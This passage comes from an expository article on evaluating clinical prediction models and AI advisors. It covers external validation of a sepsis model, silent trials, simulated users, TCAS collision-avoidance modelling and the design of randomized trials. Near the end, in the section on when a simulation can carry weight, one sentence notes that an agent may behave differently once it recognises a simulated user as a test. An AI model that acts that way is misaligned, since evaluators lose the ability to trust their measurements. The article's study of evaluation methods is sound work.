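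Several things make these results look better than they otherwise would. All four systems in the Wong study had retrained the model on their own patients, so the study tested Epic's method for building the model more than a fixed product. The alerts were also live, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics can help create the record that counts as sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases.

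Tuttle and colleagues' study, at three hospitals around Boston, is the purest external validation of the group because it tested the version that no hospital had retrained. With each patient counted once, that version's AUC was 0.86, within the range of the retrained versions. With every prediction counted, it raised about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often deal with this many false alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, which Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later true ones.

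### How many models get this far

Few models receive anything like this much outside scrutiny. Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, placed 1,063 studies published since 2015 on a six-level scale:

| Level | What the study reached | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Development only | 679 | 63.9% |
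| T1 | Validation on data from another place or period | 332 | 31.2% |
| T2 | A tool that others can use, such as a web calculator | 34 | 3.2% |
| T3 | Prospective evaluation in clinical practice | 15 | 1.4% |
| T4 | A study of the model's impact or introduction | 0 | 0% |
| T5 | Regulatory clearance or documented routine use | 3 | 0.3% |

Of the 1,063 studies, about a third got past development. Three reported clearance or routine use, but none reported on impact. Only 51 (4.8%) combined prospective data with external or temporal validation, and just 36.2% had any identifiable check of calibration, the property most likely to fail in a new hospital.

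Just two of the studies set out only to test an existing model. Nearly all the other outside tests appeared in the paper that introduced the model, so its developers had a say in which outside data to use and whether to publish the result. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, suspect that the validations that get published are mostly the favourable ones. The neurosurgery figures are consistent with this, since only 35 of the 451 studies that gave an AUC reported one below 0.70.

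The average AUC in the review was 0.86, both overall and among the externally or temporally validated studies. Because the two averages cover different sets of models, they don't show whether a model performs worse outside the setting where it was built. Reviews that compare the same model in both settings do find a loss. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that AUCs often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 in outside data.

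The share of models counted as externally validated can depend on how strictly one defines the term. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, an October 2026 review of models for an infection that affects dialysis patients, puts the share at 14% under a stricter definition and 43% under a looser one.

### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues think models should not be called "validated". Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so one good result describes only one hospital in one period. They also object to journals that require external validation in every paper introducing a model, since a team can meet the requirement by reporting only the site where the model performed well. Collins and colleagues add that people may take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use, when it may only mean that someone ran a validation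 study, perhaps with poor results.

Outside testing is still useful even if, as this argument implies, no number of hospitals would ever be enough. Repeated tests measure how much a model's performance varies, which a single test can't do. Van Calster and colleagues accept this, and say that good results from tens of varied sites would be important and reassuring.

Two COVID-19 models show how much the results of external validation can differ. Researchers tested one, which predicted deaths in hospital, on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but in a new setting the AUC could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and actual deaths could range from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice it. The other, the ISARIC 4C model, predicted which patients would deteriorate and used data from 74,944 people in nine regions of the United Kingdom.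 Its developers left out each region in turn, rebuilt the model on the other eight and tested it on the ninth. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. Testing within one country's health service is easier than testing across 16 countries, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but a British hospital would have had good reason to expect the second model to rank its patients about as well as it had ranked patients elsewhere in the country.

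A hospital would have less reason to trust a model's risk estimates than its ranking of patients, since calibration varies more. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before any hospital starts using a model. The hospital can begin with its own past records and then run the model on current patients with the scores hidden from staff.

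## Silent-mode deployment: running live with the advice hidden

Researchers call a hidden run on current patients a silent trial, or shadow trial. Tests on past records use data that has had time to arrive and be corrected. A silent trial uses whatever data the hospital has when the prediction is due, and nobody's care depends on the answer. The usual steps are these:

1. Freeze the system. The team fixes the model and the score at which it would raise an alert, because a change halfway through would mix the results of two systems.
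2. Connect it to live data, and decide what starts each prediction. It can be a clock (every 30 minutes, say) or an event, such as a doctor ordering a blood test.
3. Log every output at the moment when staff would have seen it, along with the inputs, the time and any failure to produce an output.
4. Hide the output from anyone who might act on it.
5. Wait for the true outcome and match it to the logged prediction. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, this takes at least 30 days.
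6. Compare the results with targets set before the trial, then decide whether to go on, repair the system or drop it.

The targets depend on which errors matter most. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* describes a model that identifies newly admitted patients who are likely to die within two months. Before the silent phase began, clinicians chose a positive predictive value of 75%, or one false alarm in every four alerts. A team that chooses its threshold afterwards can pick the one that makes the live results look best.

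The computing for a silent deployment can be cheap. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford for five weeks and paid less than $300 for cloud services. Staff cost more, since connecting a model to hospital records takes engineers, data scientists and people who know the records software.

### What live data reveals

Corbin and colleagues tested 12 models that predicted whether blood tests would come back abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUC on live patients than on past ones. The loss ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium, where the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The team suggests the loss may be due to changes in the patients, data that was not yet available when the models made their predictions, and differences between the live and research databases. They recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent-mode results.

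A University of Michigan team found a way to separate these causes. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a model that predicts which patients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. On records from 2019–20 its AUC was 0.778. In a silent trial on 26,864 hospital stays in 2020–21, it was 0.767. The team later extracted the same 2020–21 stays from the research database, where the data was more complete, and ran the model again. This time the AUC was 0.783. The total loss therefore has two parts:

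- Change in patients and care: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- Change in data source: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016
- Total: −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

On this estimate, live data accounted for the whole loss, and the new patients were slightly easier to rank. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The risk estimates themselves also became less accurate, but most of that decline came from the change of year.

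The comparison also showed that 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed at least once between the live and later versions. Faulty medication histories mattered most. Replacing only the live medication histories with the later ones raised the AUC for the first half of the trial from 0.769 to 0.787. On 10 of 356 days, a fault in the hospital admissions feed kept the model from producing any scores, an interruption that tests on old records do not include.

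The mix of patients can change too. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of the chest X-rays in the silent phase came from patients who got worse within 96 hours, compared with 20.3% in the test on past cases. A hospital that used the past cases to predict its false-alarm rate would have underestimated it.

### Alert volume and timing

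A silent trial lets a hospital count alerts before anyone has to respond to them. This practice predates the current wave of AI. *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes a rule-based warning about risky opioid and sedative prescriptions that ran silently for two separate months. The team mainly checked the programming in the first month and tuned the criteria in the second so that prescribers would get an acceptable number of warnings.

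Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, measured both volume and timing for a model that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in children's intensive care. It ran for 90 days at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, using a threshold that had caught 80% of emergencies in past data. An alert counted as correct only if it came between one and 24 hours before the event, since a later one would leave little time to act. The model caught 73% of 99 emergencies. The hospital's existing automated tool caught 39%, and the staff's twice-daily meetings about high-risk patients caught 23%. (The comparison with staff isn't quite fair, because they were looking for a wider range of problems over the next 12 hours.)

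There were 0.21 alerts per patient per day, and 4% were correct. A full unit of 100 beds would get about 21 alerts a day, of which about one would be correct. Some of the others were early warnings that fell outside the 24-hour window. A version of the model with 12 inputs instead of 550 caught 69% of the emergencies with about the same number of alerts. Using fewer inputs helps because each one can arrive late.

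An alert can come hours before an emergency and still be too late to help if the doctor already knows the patient is getting worse. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes comparing the time of the alert with when the patient's condition changed, as judged by independent assessors, and when staff recognised the change. An alert could save time if it comes before staff recognise the change, but it adds little after that. Such late alerts were the weakness Kamran and colleagues found in Epic's original sepsis model.

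### Language models in silent mode

Silent trials can test language models that read medical records. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its performance was measured by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. On 263 past notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. Over three months of silent use on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. Part of the drop occurred because the live test was harder, as it also covered judgements about severity and cause. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to newer note templates and a wider range of cases. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model now far behind the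 best, but the notes would change in the same way for a newer model.

Freezing such a system takes more work than freezing a sepsis score. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new model versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and the documents a model draws on change. If the system can also act, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says silent mode must prevent it from altering the clinical record as well as hide its text. A chatbot is harder to test in silent mode because the user never reacts to the new reply. Replaying past conversations has the same limitation.

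### The SickKids kidney trial

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto found a much larger fault. Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Many recover without treatment, but others have an obstruction that needs surgery, and identifying them can take years of ultrasound scans and some painful tests. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model meant to distinguish the two groups using an ultrasound image.

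From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. The team had chosen a threshold to target 90% sensitivity because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful.

| Test | Change to the system | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back past cases | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
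| First trial's data, re-run | Age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First trial's data, re-run | Images also converted to JPEG | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | Retrained on old and new cases | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

On live patients, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right obstructed kidneys. Giving the model this information barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, a format that compresses pictures and slightly alters them, while the live images were PNGs. Converting the live images to JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUC from about 0.5 to 0.85.

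That 0.85 is not independent evidence, because the team had used the same cases to find the fault. The second silent trial tested the repaired system on new cases. Its AUC of 0.91 was as good as the original result, but its specificity was 54%, so the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. With 75 obstructed kidneys among 711, about one alert in five would have been correct. The 711 also include repeat scans, as they came from only 202 children.

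Staff would probably have noticed within days that a model was flagging everybody. The Michigan fault is more worrying because nobody at the bedside would notice a slightly outdated medication history.

### A reusable system for pathology

Most teams write their own software for each silent trial. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that pathology departments can reuse. It has run at two institutions in New York and one in Munich with EAGLE, a model that predicts from ordinary slides of tumour tissue whether the cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene.

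STEP runs scheduled searches of the laboratory's records for eligible new cases and submits each slide to the frozen model. It gives each job a fingerprint made from the slide and the model version, so overlapping searches do not run the same slide twice. It can retry failed jobs, attach information that arrives later, and log each event so researchers can reconstruct what happened to a case.

This makes it possible to count failures that occur before the model runs. If 100 slides are eligible, the search finds 95, and the model returns 90 results in time, 81 of them correct, then accuracy on completed jobs is 90%, but only 81% of eligible slides received a correct answer in time. Campanella and colleagues report no accuracy results, and their three deployments mainly show that the software can be moved between hospitals.

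### Published trials and the search for standards

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched for studies published from 2015 to 2025, identified 891 articles and included 75. That is very few for all of medicine, and far fewer than the number of prediction studies Ghimire and colleagues found in neurosurgery alone.

The 75 trials overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUC and predictive values. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the site, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little about how people would work with the system. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced the review's publication in *Nature Health*, says no formal guidelines exist for silent trials.

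The published trials may also give too favourable a picture, because hospitals have little reason to write up a model they have dropped. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist who worked at SickKids, calls the hospital's silent trial the "algorithm graveyard".

McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group that is writing the missing guidance. The scoping review was part of its work. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals could use silent trials for much more than measuring accuracy, including choosing thresholds, checking fairness among local patients and testing how the system fits into daily work. The group prefers the term "translational trial" for this broader study, which would also cover law, cost and environmental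 effects. Health AI Partnership's *The CANAIRI in the coal mine* mentions a toolkit in development and early findings from a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions to reach agreement.

McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory. The case for a basic requirement is good, since the faults at SickKids and Michigan could not be seen in past data and were found without harming any patients. Requiring the full list would be harder on small hospitals, which may not have the staff for it. Some software already enforces a minimum. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), no model on that platform can show results to clinicians until it has passed a silent phase.

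### Unseen reactions and unknown outcomes

Because nobody sees the advice, a silent trial cannot show whether people would notice it, believe it or act on it. SickKids surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 respondents supported using AI in their care, but this does not predict what a surgeon will do when the model's output conflicts with her judgment. Gallifant and colleagues had to run a separate experiment to learn whether their system helped the staff who review notes.

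Hiding the advice makes the model's accuracy easier to measure, because doctors who see an alert may prevent the event it predicted, which makes a correct alert look false. Silent mode removes the model's influence on doctors, but they can still spot the danger themselves and prevent the event.

The true outcome may also remain unknown, as in tests on past records. At Michigan, clinicians tested for *C. difficile* only when they suspected it, so an alert about an infection they had missed counted as false. These missed patients are the ones an advisor could help most. At SickKids, "obstructed" meant the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

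Once the end-of-life model went live, its team collected outcomes only for flagged patients, so they could calculate how many of its warnings were correct but not how many deaths it missed. One remedy is for specialists to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the model's output. If a patient's chart doesn't settle the question, only an extra test can, and ordering one changes the patient's care.

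### When a silent system detects a danger

Suppose a silent model gives a child a very high risk of cardiac arrest and nobody at the bedside seems worried. A researcher who sees the score could warn the staff, but the trial is being run because nobody knows yet whether such warnings are any good. In Philadelphia, 24 of every 25 alerts were not followed by an emergency within the window. Passing on every alert would have exposed children to the unproven advice the trial was designed to withhold.

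The argument for speaking up is that researchers who know of a serious danger have some duty to the patient, whatever their study design. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, discuss a duty to monitor for harm and intervene when researchers collect and analyse participants' data in real time. The question is more pressing because patients in a silent trial often don't know they are in one. The ethics board in Philadelphia waived consent, and SickKids did not need it from parents.

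Researchers can avoid the dilemma by sending the scores to a server and not reading them until the trial ends. This protects the results, but it also means the researchers choose not to know what the scores are while the trial is running.

Silent trials have no formal guidelines, so there is no standard rule for when to break silence and reveal the hidden advice. The nearest precedent is the handling of incidental findings, such as a possible tumour that a researcher notices in a brain scan made for another purpose. *A Just Standard* warns against leaving these decisions to individual researchers. Data scientists usually lack the training to recognise an abnormality, and different centres would decide borderline cases differently.

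A silent trial therefore needs a rule, written before it starts, that states which outputs qualify for disclosure, which clinician checks them and how quickly. The reason to disclose is stronger for a visible finding, such as bleeding on a scan, than for a bare risk score, because the clinician can confirm the finding without trusting the model. If the clinician then warns the care team, the researchers should mark the case as no longer silent and report the results both with and without it.

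## Simulation studies: invented cases, simulated users and modelled consequences

Silent trials leave out people's reactions to the advice. Researchers can study those reactions without risk to patients by inventing part of the situation. They can write the cases, use software to simulate the person asking, or model what happens after the advice.

### Modelling the care pathway

A care-pathway model is a computer model of how patients move through a hospital or clinic. A team testing a sepsis alert this way would do roughly the following:

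1. Map the pathway from arrival through triage, tests, alert, assessment and treatment to discharge or death.
2. Put a number on each step, such as arrivals per hour, staff on duty, the alert's sensitivity and specificity, how often staff act on it, and how much earlier treatment improves survival.
3. Run thousands of simulated patients through the pathway, with and without the alert.
4. Compare waiting times, costs and deaths, then vary the uncertain numbers and run it again.

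Computer simulation is useful when alerts have to queue. Suppose one nurse receives alerts at random times, two an hour on average, and each takes 20 minutes to check. The nurse is busy two-thirds of the time, and the average alert waits 20 minutes. If a lower threshold raises the rate to 2.7 alerts an hour, the nurse is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 90 minutes. A more sensitive alert could therefore delay treatment, which no accuracy test would show.

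*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review in *JMIR AI*, found at least 886 studies from three decades that developed or evaluated clinical decision support, and fewer than 3% of them simulated the care pathway. Of the 21 studies that did, 19 estimated effects on patients, ten on processes such as waiting and referrals, and six on costs. None estimated effects on staff, such as burnout, and only five included any input describing staff, such as the chance that a doctor sees an alert and follows it.

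A model that leaves out staff behaviour overstates the benefit, because the inputs are multiplied together. The alert in the earlier example correctly flags 40 septic patients in every 1,000. Suppose nurses pass on 55% of those alerts, doctors act on 80% of the alerts they receive, half of the patients they act on would have been treated just as early without the alert, and earlier treatment lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points. The alert then prevents 40 × 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.04, or about 0.35 deaths per 1,000 patients. If earlier treatment lowers the risk by only 1 point, the alert prevents about 0.09 deaths per 1,000.

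An accuracy study supplies only the figure of 40. The modellers take the other numbers from published studies, old records, trials or clinicians' experience, and the benefit of earlier treatment is often the hardest to estimate. A pathway model is therefore better for comparing thresholds or staffing levels than for showing that an alert saves lives. It can also justify dropping a project before much money is spent, if the alert would achieve little even under generous assumptions.

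### Professionals with written cases or actors

The second design tests real doctors on invented patients. Researchers write perhaps 20 cases, or train actors to play the patients, and a panel of experts agrees on the right answers beforehand. The researchers then randomly assign some of the doctors to see the advisor's output and compare the two groups' scores.

The results have often been disappointing. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. It also cites one in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. These experiments used older models, but they show why testing a model alone is not a substitute for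 testing doctors who use it.

One of the cited studies, by Goh and others, has "a randomized clinical trial" in its title, although the doctors worked on written cases. Randomization makes the comparison fair, so if the doctors with advice score higher, the advice is very probably the reason. But nobody receives treatment, so the study can measure only a process endpoint, and the doctors may behave differently on a ward. A doctor in a study reads one case at a time, with no other patients waiting, and knows that somebody is marking the answers.

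The mix of cases can also distort the result. If half of the written cases involve sepsis, the alert from the earlier example is right 89% of the time, compared with about 30% in the hospital, so doctors who learn to trust it in the study would have good reason to doubt it at work.

Whoever writes a case decides which facts matter, which is part of the doctor's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first words and a finished case the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study in which doctors needed only the referral letter and the patient's own account to reach the finally accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Actors playing patients test this stage better than written cases do, because the doctor has to ask the questions.

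### The Oxford study of chatbots and the public

Bean and colleagues used the same design with members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could plausibly indicate.

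The team recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant was given one or two scenarios, and for each one chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group supplied 600 answers.

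The team also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| | Models alone | Simulated patients using the models | People using the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

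Information went missing in the conversations. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of them, compared with 95% when the models had the full text. In 16 of 30 conversations the team read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described the headache to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

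Users also missed correct suggestions in the models' replies. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

A developer who tested the models only on exam questions would not have foreseen this. The team compared the models' scores on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions with users' results, and the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

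Simulated patients predicted people's results little better. A 10-point rise in their level-of-care score from one scenario to another went with a rise of only 2 to 3 points in people's scores, whereas perfect prediction would have meant a 10-point rise. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

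The models in this study are far behind today's, and newer ones may generate better questions for users. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher test scores will carry over to real users. Newer models also still make triage errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases, so these errors were not caused by users leaving out information.

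The Oxford experiment is itself a simulation, since healthy people read about symptoms they did not have. A real patient might describe the pain better because they have felt it, or worse because they are afraid. The study is strong evidence that the cheaper tests miss something important, but weaker evidence about how much chatbots help or harm sick people.

### Software that plays the user

Developers keep using simulated users because they are cheap and thousands of new ones can be generated at any time. The developer gives one language model a role, some facts and a goal, and lets it talk to the advisor until the task ends. A program or another model then scores the result.

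The largest comparison of simulated users with people concerns customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a standard test, with the same AI agent serving them all. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching as much as 77.8%.

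Simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. They gave their details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. One model, when instructed to behave more like the people in the study, matched some of their habits better but resembled them less overall.

The automatic scoring had faults too. It checks whether the agent left the customer database in exactly the expected state. Users judged that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures were successes. They also judged that a third of those it passed were failures or only partial successes.

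Tests with simulated users can understate or overstate how well an agent does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers on 18 of the retail tasks. The agent succeeded 31% of the time with Americans on the hardest tasks, which it had always failed with a simulated user. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the researchers chose those tasks because the agent had failed them. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. Changing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's overall score by up to 9 points.

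An average can also hide worse results for some groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks from speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of tasks from speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated users predicted the second group's results less accurately. One remedy is to base simulated users on a known population. For *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing triage chatbots, teams that run health programmes in South Africa, Kenya and India checked the simulated users against the people those programmes serve.

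### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best case for simulation comes from aviation. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a cockpit advisor that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It tells the pilot to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before a predicted collision, but the pilot still flies the manoeuvre. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate to send them in opposite directions.

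No trial could measure whether TCAS prevents collisions, since jet airliners have about one mid-air collision in 100 million flight hours. Flight tests can cover only a few situations, as *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) points out, and the American regulator wants rigorous safety studies before anyone installs such a system. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe how engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory produce the missing evidence:

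1. They collect thousands of hours of radar data and pick out the occasions when aircraft came close together.
2. They turn these into an encounter model, a statistical description of how often each combination of speed, angle and manoeuvre occurs.
3. They draw new encounters from the model at random, up to a million in about three and a half hours.
4. They run each encounter with and without TCAS, using the same certified code that flies in real aircraft, along with models of sensor error, of what pilots can see and of how they respond.
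5. They count near mid-air collisions, meaning that the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The main result is the risk ratio:

Risk ratio = probability of a near collision with TCAS ÷ probability of a near collision without it

A ratio of 1 means TCAS makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. In simulations of European airspace, the ratio was about 0.02 when both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots obeyed it, a fiftyfold reduction in risk. When one pilot did not respond, the ratio was 0.23. If that happened in one encounter in ten, the overall ratio would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.23, or about 0.04, twice what it would be if both pilots always obeyed.

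TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is designed on the assumption that a pilot told to climb will start within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. Lincoln Laboratory checked this assumption against eight months of radar recordings around Boston and found that only 13% of pilots' responses met it. In 63% of cases pilots moved the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved the wrong way. Some of those pilots could probably see the other aircraft and decided they did not need the advice.

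Simulation can also show that a good advisor may be unsafe in a new setting. When the engineers modelled TCAS on the Global Hawk, a drone flown by a pilot on the ground, the risk ratio rose sharply once the response delay passed 10 to 15 seconds. With long enough delays, TCAS could create more risk than it removed.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Russian Tupolev airliner approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the collision avoidance system TCAS. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

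The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU concluded that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions. It also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so a crew with two conflicting instructions had no clear rule about which to obey.

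TCAS can reverse its instructions when a situation gets worse, and a reversal might have saved both aircraft. Kuchar and Drumm explain that none came because the unit on the Tupolev, which had priority and so controlled reversals, calculated that the aircraft would miss each other. That calculation was based on its own crew climbing as instructed. Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have helped, because another rule blocked reversals while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in height.

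After the accident, investigators searched European records and found ten events, including Überlingen, in which a crew flew against the advice, the software did not reverse it, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that this happened more than 50 times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about every four years. Before the accident, it had developed a software change that drops the 100-foot rule and checks whether the aircraft is following the advice.

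In simulated encounters where one crew disobeyed and the change made a difference, it increased the vertical distance between the aircraft 92% of the time. It prevented a near collision in 22% of these encounters and caused a near collision in 2%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) later tested version 7.1, which includes the change, in simulations of 500,000 sampled encounters under various assumptions about equipment and pilots' responses.

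ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, depends on modelling even more. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, explain that TCAS's rules are hard to modify or adapt to new kinds of sensor. For ACAS X, engineers instead have a computer work out the best advice for each situation in advance, using a statistical model of how encounters unfold. A mistaken assumption about pilots can then affect both the design and its testing.

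The simulations are still weakest in how they model pilots. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss note that the usual models ignore the circumstances of each encounter, and so can underestimate the risk where pilots are unlikely to respond. They built a replacement from radar recordings. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that safety studies have also paid too little attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots.

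### When a simulation can carry weight

A simulation can support a release decision only if somebody has checked its model of the environment against the real one. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview* requires encounter models to use operational data, to vary with region and altitude, and to reflect how aircraft really fly. A hospital could apply a similar standard by checking that a pathway model reproduces last year's queues and deaths before trusting its forecast for next year. That check would still not prove that earlier treatment helps, because last year's records do not show what would have happened to the same patients with the alert.

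The model of how people respond has to be based on observing them, because designers' expectations can be as wrong as those about pilots were. Not every test has to be repeated with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. They warn that agreement among several simulators is no substitute for testing with people, and that results from customer service may not apply to medicine. An agent may also behave differently with a real user than with a simulated one it recognises as a test.

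A random sample of ordinary flights would contain almost no near collisions, so the engineers sample from close encounters and estimate separately how often those occur. They account for equipment failures with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate faults. Testers of a medical chatbot could likewise simulate extra cases with sudden headaches and vague first messages, and estimate separately how common these are. But a simulation contains only the kinds of event its builders put in, and running it more times reduces random error without correcting a wrong assumption. Aviation engineers find missing events by monitoring real flights, and add what they learn to the models.

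Most simulations of medical advisors have had no such checks. They can still help developers find faults and discard weak versions, since a chatbot that fails with a calm, articulate simulated user will probably also fail with a frightened parent. Even that inference is uncertain, because real customers often succeeded at tasks where Seshadri and colleagues' simulated customers had always failed.

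## Randomized trials: measuring what the advice changes

To find out whether advice helps, researchers have to compare people whose decisions involved it with similar people whose decisions did not. Finding similar people is difficult, which weakened the evidence for the Leeds abdominal-pain program and the TREWS sepsis alert. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the advice at random. Any other differences between the groups at the start, including ones nobody recorded, are then due to chance, and they tend to shrink as the trial grows.

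Accuracy studies cannot replace randomized trials, because the effect of acting on a prediction depends partly on how people and institutions respond (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2026).

### Designing a trial of advice

Researchers can randomize patients, clinicians or whole sites. Randomizing patients usually needs the fewest people, but the same doctor may then treat patients in both groups and use what she learns from the advice on patients assigned to go without it, which researchers call contamination. Suppose the advice raises the share of correct treatments from 60% to 70%, but doctors who have seen it also improve to 65% with the comparison patients. The trial will measure a gain of 5 points instead of 10. Randomizing doctors or hospitals reduces contamination but requires more patients, because patients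 of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information.

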